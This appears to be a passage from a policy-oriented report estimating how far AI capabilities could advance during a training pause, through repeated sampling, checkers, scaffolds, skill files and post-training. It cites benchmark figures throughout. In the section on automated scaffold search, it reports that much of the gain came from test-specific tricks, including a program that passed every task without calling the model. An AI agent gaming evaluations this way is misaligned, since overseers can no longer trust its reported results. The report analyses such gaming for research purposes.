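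Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second model. Mixing in Google's Gemma-7B added 1.6 points, but it would have added 5 if the two models' failures had been unrelated.

Imperfect checkers reduce the gains further. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that software tests and AI judges pass some wrong answers, so a user who keeps trying until something passes may end up with one of those. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. Let t be the share of correct answers that the checker passes and f the share of wrong ones. If the user picks at random among the answers that pass, the chance of a correct result is

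S(n) = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n), where s = tp + f(1 − p)

As n grows, the chance rises toward a limit of tp/s. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, with p at 5 per cent and a checker that passes every correct answer.

| Wrong answers that pass | Success with 50 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 100% |
| 1% | 80% | 84% |
| 5% | 51% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |

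A checker that passes one wrong answer in 20 therefore cuts the success rate from 92 to 51 per cent. Real checkers can pass a larger share of wrong answers. The original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31 per cent of those written by GPT-4o. A better model's mistakes look more like correct answers, so it needs a stricter checker.

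Adding more AI judges doesn't always help, because they often make the same mistake. On a set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and asking for nine verdicts instead of one made almost no difference. On GPQA, the extra verdicts gave a gain of up to 4.8 points. These figures come from models that are now old, and the error rates for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be different, but the limit applies to any model whose checker makes mistakes.

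### Voting and combining attempts

A user without a checker can take the model's most common answer. This works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If one wrong answer is more common, extra attempts won't correct it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, voting stopped improving at near 43 per cent on the maths problems, although at least one attempt was right on 98 per cent of them.

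Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, which essays never do. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tries to solve this by grouping a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers by meaning. This helped on maths, but on open-ended writing the gains were fractions of a point on a ten-point scale. On questions that need a long answer, 32 attempts added 0.17 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.60, so there may have been no gain. A larger model might do better, but the result fits the wider pattern that extra attempts help most where answers are easy to compare or check.

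The model can also read several of its own attempts and write a better one. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) repeats this step many times. The model first writes 16 solutions. It then writes 16 new ones, and for each it receives four of the old solutions, chosen at random, with an instruction to improve on them. The new solutions replace the old ones, and the model repeats the process with them. After ten rounds, the method picks one of the final solutions at random.

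The table shows how this affected the scores of Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. Two of the four tests are maths competitions, and the other two cover programming and graduate-level knowledge.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Revising one solution repeatedly | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
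| Majority vote | 68.3% | 35.0% | – | 48.2% |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

Plain voting achieves most of the gain on AIME, but combining solutions works much better than voting on HMMT, the harder competition. Combining also works on programs, which rarely match closely enough for a vote. It adds less than six points on knowledge questions. The procedure generates about 160 times as many solutions as a single attempt. It is also limited by the solutions the model can find, because success rates level off near the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the pool.

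The effect of extra computation at inference also depends on how the model was trained. After Venkatraman and colleagues trained the model with ordinary RL, recursive self-aggregation worked less well on four of five tests. RL that included practice in combining solutions improved the results on four of the five.

*HeavySkill* (2026) reports that having a model deliberate over several parallel attempts works better than simple voting among them, and that large open models such as Kimi K2 Thinking often get near-perfect scores this way on several tests.

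Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had gpt-oss-120b write up to 5,000 programs for each part of each problem in the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. Their software ran the programs on test inputs and grouped the programs that behaved identically. The model then compared programs from different groups in a tournament, and the software submitted the best, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem. Increasing the number of programs per part from 50 to 5,000 raised the score from 332 to 447 out of 600, enough for a gold medal.

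The method of choosing among the programs mattered as much as the number of programs. Choosing at random from the same 5,000 scored 300, and ranking the groups by majority vote scored 314. DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model gained less from extra attempts than gpt-oss-120b did, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the number of attempts.

### Open models against stronger closed ones

If spending more computation on each task can make up for weaker training, people using released weights could catch up with closed models during a pause. Goemans, Altman and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that this extra computation is already narrowing the gap. For example, they say DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

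| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro | Speciale's tokens as a multiple of Gemini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 1.5 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 1.7 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad maths) | 78.3 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3 | 88.7 | 90.7 | 2.1 |
| GPQA | 82.4 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1 | 30.6 | 37.7 | 2.3 |

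The model that beat Gemini was Speciale, a separate version that DeepSeek trained only on reasoning tasks, with a weaker penalty for long answers. Someone with the ordinary V3.2 weights couldn't get these scores just by letting the model run longer, so the example shows what RL and longer inference achieve together. Speciale beat Gemini only on maths, and stayed 6 or 7 points behind on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, despite using at least twice as many tokens. DeepSeek attributes V3.2's narrower knowledge of the world to its lower total training compute.

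Newer results confirm that open models do best when they have a reliable checker. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a model can keep revising until its proof passes. *h1* (2026) ran the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash in a simple loop of this kind, spending at most $14.35 per problem. The model solved 43 problems from FATE-X, a theorem-proving test, while Leanstral 1.5, a model built for such proofs, had solved 34. In the same loop, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38 per problem.

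Open models can also make up for lower ability with lower prices. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to turn two units of textbook material into Lean proofs. This cost $4.24, compared with an estimated $26.68 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so six runs of the open model would cost less than one run of the closed model. The open model took about two and a half times as long.

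On some tasks, extra reasoning hardly helps. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tests agents on programming tasks that involve the weights of open language models. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 4.1 to 7.5, a gain too small to distinguish clearly from chance. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0.

On some problems, even the best closed models gain little from more spending. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five of them one attempt at each of 68 mathematical conjectures, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. Two successes are too few for a precise comparison, but they suggest that a better model can matter more than a large budget on the hardest problems.

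### How far inference can replace training

Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the most useful general estimate. Drawing on earlier work by Epoch AI, Ord estimates that using ten times as much inference compute has about the same effect as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute would then match a 9- to 100-fold increase in pre-training compute. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases, and further gains require new research.

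Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. For this to work, each of the four tenfold increases in inference must improve performance as much as about 5.6 times more training compute would. That rate is within his range, but many methods would level off before inference had grown 10,000-fold. The example is better treated as a possibility that regulators should allow for on suitable tasks than as a typical result.

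For a few tasks, the cost would be manageable. At Together AI's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro, one attempt of 50,000 tokens costs 50 cents, so 100 attempts cost $50 and 10,000 cost $5,000.

Spending more computation on each task reaches its limit sooner when the model has almost no chance of success. If one attempt in a million is correct, a user needs about 700,000 attempts for a 50% chance of getting a correct one, and a near-perfect checker to recognise it.

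AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, shows how much search can achieve with a perfect way to score results. The final network was rated 3,055 without searching ahead, about the level of a professional player, and 5,185 with search, far above any human. Its developers also used search during training, repeatedly teaching the network to choose the moves that a slower search had found. Ord suggests that language models might improve in the same way, which would turn temporary gains from inference into permanent ones. He notes that laboratories had not visibly made this work for language models by October 2025, and that it might work only in fields such as maths and programming.

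Developers can also prepare for heavy inference before a pause begins. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that if users will sample a model many times, the best use of a given compute budget is to train a smaller model on more text than usual, which reduces the computation needed for each attempt.

Past progress also indicates how much inference matters. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compares models' scores with the cost of running each test, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It estimates that the best models improved 48 per cent faster on GPQA, 12 per cent faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14 per cent faster on AIME-style maths problems than cost-efficient models would have at a constant cost per test. Holding inference spending constant would therefore have slowed progress by about 32 per cent on GPQA and by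 11 or 12 per cent on the other two.

The trend for the best models is based on only seven models for GPQA and five for each of the other tests. When Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for cost, the GPQA trend did not change among those seven models, but it roughly halved among cost-efficient models. Using more computation on each task could therefore account for anywhere from none to about half of the progress on GPQA. On the other two tests, most estimates suggest that better models accounted for most of the improvement, and much of that would need further training.

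### Cheaper inference during a pause

Chip factories would keep running during a pause on training, and inference would keep getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Much of this drop came from new models that do the same work with less computation, and someone running unchanged weights would not get that part of the savings.

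For cost-efficient open models, the price fell about 4.6-fold a year. Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, based on an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. The remaining factor of about 3.2 includes better training data, distillation, new model designs and better software for running models. Of these, only the software makes existing weights cheaper to run. Someone holding fixed weights would therefore gain about 1.4-fold a year from hardware, plus whatever the software adds.

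Over three years, the hardware gain alone comes to about 2.9-fold. At Ord's exchange rate, that is equivalent to 1.7 to 2.9 times as much pre-training, a modest gain for that period. Cheaper chips would do more to increase the number of people who could afford to run a big model at all.

The growing stock of chips would matter more to those who can buy many of them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the cost of reaching any given level of performance fell. During a pause, companies could keep spending more to run the models they already had, so whoever owned the most hardware would get the best results.

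The sixteen-chip machine that one user set up for Kimi K3 could make about 250 attempts of 50,000 tokens a day. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the machine has a 2.5 per cent chance of solving it in a day. A company with a thousand times as many chips would almost certainly solve it the same day. But after a month the small machine's chance is about 53 per cent, so a group that has one problem, a good way to check answers and time to wait doesn't need a data centre.

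### Why possession of the weights matters somewhat less

Ord argues that heavy use of inference makes both stolen and openly released weights somewhat less important. Having the weights saves a company the cost of training the model, but not the cost of running it. If good performance takes 100 times as much inference, a company serving millions of people must still pay for nearly all of that computing. A rival with more chips could offer a better service with the same weights.

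He makes an exception for people who want excellent results on only a few tasks, since they can spend heavily on each one. Goemans and colleagues' conclusion that inference narrows the gap fits these users best. Owners of closed models can also buy more inference, and the theorem-proving results show that they may still do much better. However, the existence of a more capable closed model does not make a released one less dangerous.

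Ord's example of such a task is gathering information for chemical or biological weapons. As with RL, the gain is probably smaller there than in breaking into software, because there is no automatic checker.

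## Tools and the software around the model

Anyone with released weights can also improve the scaffold, which many researchers call a harness. When a model repairs a program, for example, the scaffold shows it the files, runs the commands it writes and returns the results.

### One agent loop

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how the loop works in Qwen Code, an open-source scaffold for the Qwen models. Suppose the task is to fix a function that averages a list of numbers, because a test crashes when the list is empty.

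1. The scaffold sends the model its standing instructions, a list of tools and the task.
2. The model writes that it should first confirm the failure, and calls the shell tool with the command that runs the tests.
3. The scaffold runs the command in an isolated environment and adds the error message to the conversation.
4. The model reads the message and calls the file-reading tool to look at the function.
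5. It finds the division by zero and calls the editing tool to add a line for empty lists.
6. It runs the tests again. If they pass, it gives a final answer and the loop ends. If not, it continues from the new error.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold resends the whole conversation each time. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a 50-step job sends about 2.5 million tokens, and in a longer job the conversation can exceed what the model can process at once. Many scaffolds therefore shorten old results, and some give the model a place for notes. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold in which the model keeps a to-do list of up to ten items. The software puts the current list into the prompt and reminds the model to update it after several rounds without a change.

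### How better software raises the success rate

Some of the largest gains come from removing an obstacle that has little to do with the model's ability. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested the open model GLM 5.1 on 350 software bugs, using the same scaffold with two different connections to the test. With the simpler connection, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format that lists each altered line and its position. The model solved 19.3 per cent of the tasks, and 69 per cent of its patches could not be applied. When the model instead edited the files directly and the software produced the patch, the model solved 71.2 per cent.

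How a scaffold handles old tool results also matters, and the best approach depends on how much context the model has. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context. A scaffold that shortened older tool results and intervened when the model stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same scaffold also helped three other models without any adjustment. Hu and colleagues tested compression with a limit of 350,000 tokens, on tasks where the model had to rebuild a whole program. Compression cut input tokens by more than half but lowered the scores of two strong models by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed details they needed later.

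A scaffold can also help a model find information it would otherwise miss. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out* that took two searches to answer. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 runs. With an improved scaffold that searched for the name found in the first search, the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly in 122 of 128 runs.

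### The same model in different scaffolds

Once a scaffold works properly, swapping it for another usually changes scores much less. *Claw-SWE-Bench* compares seven scaffolds on three models, running each pair three times. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three scaffolds on a cleaned-up set of 642 programming tasks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three scaffolds, mainly on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many runs unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance.

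| Source | Model | Scaffolds | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | Qwen 3.6-flash | 7 | 38.5% | 62.8% |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | GLM 5.1 | 7 | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 7 | 71.5% | 81.7% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Inkling | 3 | 84.1% | 91.6% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Kimi K3 | 3 | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | GLM-5.3 | 3 | 95.6% | 96.6% |
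| Liu and Han | Qwen3.8-27B | 3 | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Liu and Han | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (two runs) | 3 | 81.8% | 83.6% |

Much of the 24-point spread for Qwen 3.6-flash comes from GenericAgent, a cheap scaffold that came last with all three models, and a version evolved from it. Without those two scaffolds, the three models' spreads shrink to 10.3, 4.4 and 5.6 points. The spreads for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are small partly because both models solve nearly every task. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 depending on the scaffold, and Inkling between 21 and 32.

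Liu and Han's repeated runs are the best reason to doubt claims that scaffolds make a large difference. On 45 difficult tasks, changing the scaffold altered a median of 13 per cent of outcomes, the same as rerunning the original scaffold. Changing the model altered 26 per cent. Many published comparisons rely on single runs, so some of the differences they report are probably due to chance.

In some cases the choice of scaffold does matter, but the effect depends on the model it is paired with. The scaffold OpenCode trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not let the model continue when an answer hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led another scaffold by 14 points on the 45 difficult tasks. The differences may be larger outside programming. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a pre-planned comparison by Starace that found effects of up to 28 points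 on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks.

Scaffolds differ more reliably in how many tokens they use than in how many tasks they solve. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, but the least efficient scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the most efficient. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore make more attempts by using a more efficient scaffold.

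### Written instruction files

An instruction file, or skill, is a document that explains how to do a type of job, sometimes with example scripts. The agent opens it when it seems relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on 87 tasks in eight fields, using 18 combinations of model and scaffold and three attempts at each task. Human-written files raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, a gain of 16.6 points. An earlier version of the study, summarised in *SoK* (2026), found a gain of 16.2 points.

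Open models were among the biggest winners, all of them running here in the same scaffold as GPT-5.5.

| Model | Without files | With files |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% |

GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 with the files beat GPT-5.5 without them. GPT-5.5 also improves with the files, so they narrow the gap between open and closed models without closing it. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 18.9 in cybersecurity, but 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, where models have probably had more relevant training.

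The average likely overstates what a typical user would gain, because reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, and every remaining task came with a file written by someone who knew the field. In the earlier version, the files made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks. When three leading closed models first wrote their own files instead of using the experts', their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no files. A pause would give people years to write more of these files, which are as easy to share as any other text.

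### Automated search for better scaffolds

A model can also search for improvements to the scaffold. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system in which a coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of every scaffold tried so far, writes new versions, tests them and repeats the process. After 40 versions, gpt-oss-120b classified 48.6 per cent of texts correctly across three unseen test sets, compared with 40.9 per cent using the best earlier scaffold.

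Later work suggests that much of the apparent gain from such searches doesn't carry over to new tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 cases in which a search had significantly raised the score on the tasks it used. To find the cause, the researchers removed tricks specific to the test and gave the original scaffold as much computation as the new one. On average, the tricks explained 54 per cent of the gain and extra computation 14 per cent, which leaves at most 32 per cent for real improvement. In one case, the search produced a 503-line program that completed every task in a simulated household without calling the language model. More of the gain looked real on software bugs, but two of the five scaffolds that improved there did worse than the original on new tasks.

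*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold search with repeated attempts at the same budget. On Terminal-Bench, with tests to pick out a correct answer, five ordinary attempts solved 82.0 per cent of tasks on average across three closed models, while five rounds of scaffold search solved 79.0 per cent. A single attempt with the improved scaffold solved 69.7 per cent, only about two points more than with the original.

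Search did much better on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can adapt to new rules. Adjusting the scaffold to each game beat repeated refinement in a fixed scaffold by 80 per cent at the same budget. Outsiders have also done well on the older ARC-AGI puzzles, where J. Berman reached the highest score at the time with what was essentially a search over prompts. Goemans and colleagues cite the company Poetiq to argue that a model's developer may not find the best scaffold before release.

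Even a real gain may not extend to harder problems. Kim and colleagues found that a better scaffold put gpt-oss-20b 16 points ahead of the larger gpt-oss-120b on a legal test with one attempt per question, but with 64 attempts the larger model led by 4 points. The scaffold had mostly made the smaller model more reliable on questions it could already answer sometimes, as short runs of RL do.

Some methods now select changes that are likely to transfer to other tasks. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the tasks it searched but lost 4.1 on another programming test. The paper's own method gained 3.2 points on that other test. Scaffolds can also transfer between models. In *TTHE* (2026), a scaffold developed with a DeepSeek model raised GPT-5.5's score on the same batch of database questions from 36 to 68 per cent.

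### Six layers of capability

One commentator on data-centre moratoriums divides an AI system's capability into six layers:

1. pre-training
2. post-training
3. computation spent on each task
4. the scaffold
5. the context the model receives, including prompts and instruction files
6. the surrounding digital world, such as data services and checking tools built for AI agents

On this view, a moratorium on data centres restricts the first three layers but barely affects the last three, which consist mostly of text, ordinary code and ideas. A training pause would restrict even less, since it doesn't affect the third layer and may not affect the second.

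The commentator expects substantial progress in the upper layers but guesses that the total remaining gain might be two- or threefold rather than tenfold. The guess has no unit, so nobody can test it exactly. The instruction files in *SkillsBench* multiplied the success rate by about 1.5, and Lewis's handling of old results gave a factor of about 1.7. A few such improvements together could double the success rate on specialised work that a model now usually fails. On routine programming, Kimi K3 already solves over 95 per cent of the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, so almost the only gain left is lower cost.

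### Whether better models absorb the gains

A good scaffold matters less on familiar tasks as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8 per cent with a minimal scaffold and 63.7 per cent with its developer's own, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2 and 76.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern among Qwen models on bug fixing, where the advantage of a full-featured scaffold over a minimal one fell from about 6 points to 2.7.

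Steady work on scaffolds doesn't guarantee progress either. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model on 50 tasks. Success did not improve significantly, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several points, but a large gain would probably have shown up.

The trend reverses on longer, less familiar work. When Hu and colleagues tested models on rebuilding whole programs, the full-featured scaffold helped the weaker ones little but raised the scores of the strongest two from 42.9 to 51.7 and from 45.1 to 52.5. Goemans and colleagues likewise argue that simple aids matter less as models improve, while complex systems can become more valuable.

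During a pause, fewer new models would arrive to make existing scaffolds redundant, so improvements to scaffolds would stay useful for longer. But the best open models already have many of the simple gains built in, so people would have to look for more in long projects and specialised fields.

### Teams of agents

Some scaffolds let the main agent hand part of a job to a subagent, another run of the model with an empty history and a limited set of tools. Hu and colleagues tested this on the two strongest models. Subagents with general roles, such as designer or programmer, lowered the scores, while subagents made for the task raised them by 5.9 and 4.5 points. The task-specific subagents studied the original program, compared its outputs with the copy's and reviewed the final version.

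Dividing the work better can make it more focused. When one model rebuilt the data-processing tool jq in the minimal scaffold, it ran the original program 133 times to study it, and its copy passed 25 per cent of the tests. In a scaffold with task-specific subagents and other aids, the model ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68 per cent.

Hu and colleagues did not test subagents on weak models, but general teams failed even with strong models, so large gains with weak ones are unlikely. The commentator who described the six layers also tried to run teams of coding agents, with limited success, and suspects that they may need more capable models. If so, a freeze on new base models would also indirectly hold back agent teams, which are part of the upper layers.

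### The cost of developing a scaffold

Developing a scaffold requires inference to test each new version, but this takes far less computation than training. A typical Meta-Harness search tests about 60 versions. Running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on all 350 tasks in *Claw-SWE-Bench* costs $36 with the best-scoring scaffold, and the shorter 80-task version costs about a quarter as much. Testing 60 versions on the shorter set would cost around $550, or about $5,900 with GLM 5.1. The agent that writes the new versions adds to this cost because it reads some of the logs, which can reach 10 million tokens per test.

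Finding small improvements reliably takes more tests. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. Detecting a 2-point difference would take roughly 2,800 tasks. At DeepSeek's prices, that would cost about $290 per scaffold, which an individual could afford. Outsiders also have the skill to build such systems. Goemans and colleagues note that several independent groups have made agents that look for software vulnerabilities, and that a successful design spreads freely once people know how it works.

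A larger testing budget doesn't ensure a better result. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) compares search methods whose testing budgets differ by a factor of up to 24, and the method with the smallest budget won or tied in eight of twelve comparisons. That method checked the effect of each change more closely, while relying on overall scores could make lucky runs look like progress.

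## How far the gains could run in a pause of several years

The gains from RL, distillation, more inference compute and better scaffolds mostly came from a few months' work on fairly new base models. A pause could last for years, and nobody has spent years improving one modern base model without a better one replacing it.

### An untested ceiling

One researcher argued on an AI safety forum in 2026 that nobody can put an upper limit on what today's models could do. As a test, the researcher proposed the claim that today's best models could automate 95 per cent of the tasks in current AI research, given a strong team, four years and a tenth of the compute used to pre-train them. The researcher thought most people who worry about AI risk would call this claim false but would have no way to show it.

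Showing how far the gains could run would take a determined attempt to get everything out of one model, by every method from prompting to reinforcement learning, and developers have little reason to make one. They keep a base model for a little under a year and a flagship version for a few months. If a team spent two years perfecting one model, ordinary users of the latest release would overtake it. Developers' goals also change, from chatbots in 2023 and 2024 to coding agents in 2025 and 2026. On this account, the last models that people explored thoroughly were BERT, a Google text model from 2018, and ResNet-50, an image-recognition model from 2015, because thousands of researchers spent years on them. Big improvements can also go undiscovered for a long time. For example, the public saw no reasoning models until late 2024.

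One critic replied that "95 per cent of tasks" is too vague to test and may already be true on some readings. If the claim means nearly full automation, the critic thought one could get a fairly good idea of whether it holds by studying trends with some effort.

Another commenter compared AI with computer chips. Chip makers turned to multi-core processors only when an older way of speeding up single cores stopped working, and AI developers may likewise be neglecting good methods because others currently bring larger gains. A sceptic replied that chip progress depended on ever more research money, so a government could stop much of it by restricting the inputs. The commenter agreed but said the government would have to restrict every input, including post-training, data and elicitation as well as pre-training.

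The claim allows less compute than it seems to. Cursor probably spent five or six times the compute of its base model on Composer 2.5, more than fifty times what the claim allows, and got a very good coding model rather than an automated researcher. The claim therefore depends on what people could invent in four years. BERT is also an awkward example, because years of study never turned it into anything that could carry out a research project. The argument gives good reason to distrust anyone who sets a low limit on the gains, but it provides little evidence that the limit is high.

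Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks how much capability could still grow under similar conditions: the weights of a model as good as Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra are public, a team may spend perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year on changing them, and scaffolds keep improving. He had not seen a great analysis of this question.

### A rough estimate from yearly rates

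The share of ordinary progress that comes from post-training is a simple starting point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) divides yearly progress into three parts. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about 3-fold a year. Post-training, which here includes tools, scaffolds and better use of inference, adds the equivalent of another 3-fold gain a year.

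These factors multiply, to 4.5 × 3 × 3 = 40.5, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round down to "more than 30x". To divide the total into shares, one compares the logarithms:

ln 3 / ln 40.5 = 1.10 / 3.70 ≈ 0.30

On these figures, a pause that stopped everything except post-training would slow progress to about 30 per cent of its usual yearly rate. Four years of pause would yield about as much progress as 1.2 ordinary years.

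More progress would continue if developers could use better algorithms in new training runs below the limit. If the limit equals the largest run made before the pause, only the growth in compute stops, and progress continues at ln 9 / ln 40.5, or 59 per cent, of its ordinary rate. If the limit is a tenth of that run, algorithms improving 3-fold a year would need 2.1 years before a permitted run could match it. A four-year pause would therefore bring 2.4 ordinary years' worth of progress under the higher limit and 1.8 under the lower one.

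All three rates are uncertain. Training compute has grown 4.5-fold a year since 2010, but for 2022 to 2024 the 90 per cent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Recent growth may also have been slower than the long-run trend. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so at 4.5-fold a year the largest runs would use about 2 × 10²⁷ three years later. Yet Anthropic's chief architect has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶. If they are typical, growth was no more than about 1.7-fold a year.

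The rate of algorithmic progress is even less certain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of 10-fold gains a year. The 3-fold figure for post-training is an informal estimate by Anthropic.

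The table shows how much of ordinary yearly progress would continue if one of these rates were different. The last column assumes developers may still do training runs as large as the largest one before the pause.

| Yearly rates | Post-training only | Post-training and better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| As MacAskill and Moorhouse give them | 30% | 59% |
| Compute grows 1.7-fold instead of 4.5-fold | 40% | 81% |
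| Algorithms improve 10-fold instead of 3-fold | 22% | 69% |
| Post-training slows to 1.5-fold during the pause | 11% | 41% |

Faster algorithms make post-training a smaller part of progress, but they also make a limit on the size of runs less effective.

Ivanov found that about 52 per cent of the improvement in open models did not depend on better pretraining loss. This finding is more useful than any row of this table because it comes from measured models. His interval of 35 to 75 per cent lies entirely above the 30 per cent estimate, perhaps because he covers the period when developers were expanding RL fastest. But his figure includes gains from changes to the base models that did not lower their loss, and a pause would stop some of those. Both estimates also mostly describe the time before early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster, according to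 Cotra and Denain. A third to a half of ordinary progress seems a fair guess for the first year of a pause on new base models.

### One ageing base

Later years are harder to estimate, because these rates come from a period when developers kept applying their methods to better base models. MacAskill and Moorhouse caution that the inputs to training complement each other, so nobody can simply extrapolate the gains from one input over several orders of magnitude. For example, post-training gains of 3-fold a year would, over four years, amount to an 81-fold gain on a single base model.

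GPT-2 shows how badly the extrapolation can fail. OpenAI trained it with about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and released the full weights in November 2019. If post-training gains had been equivalent to tripling its training compute every year since, GPT-2 would now perform like a model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of what GPT-4 took. Nobody has got close to that performance from GPT-2. Few people have tried, since better models were always available, and a large modern base model surely has more room for improvement. Still, a small old model doesn't keep improving at the industry's pace as new methods appear.

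Soon after Davidson and colleagues published their survey of post-training techniques, two risk-assessment researchers tried to use it to forecast how the gains would grow over time. They wanted to know how dangerous a model might become after its weights were released or stolen. They produced only very rough rates of improvement and described much of the work as guesswork. Their main conclusion was that existing data could not support a good forecast, and they called for experiments on how well techniques combine and on dangerous skills in particular.

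That caution has held up well. Nearly all the techniques in the survey dated from 2022 and 2023, before developers trained reasoning models with large amounts of RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time those models arrived, along with greater use of RL and inference. A forecast based on the surveyed techniques would have missed this gain, the largest of the next two years. 
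Extrapolating from the reasoning-model years could now overestimate future gains if that jump happened only once.

Epoch AI also found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which was based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not been training their models for such conditions. If that explains the result, recent post-training gains are narrower than the headline scores suggest and may not extend to all kinds of work.

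### Reasons to expect a slowdown

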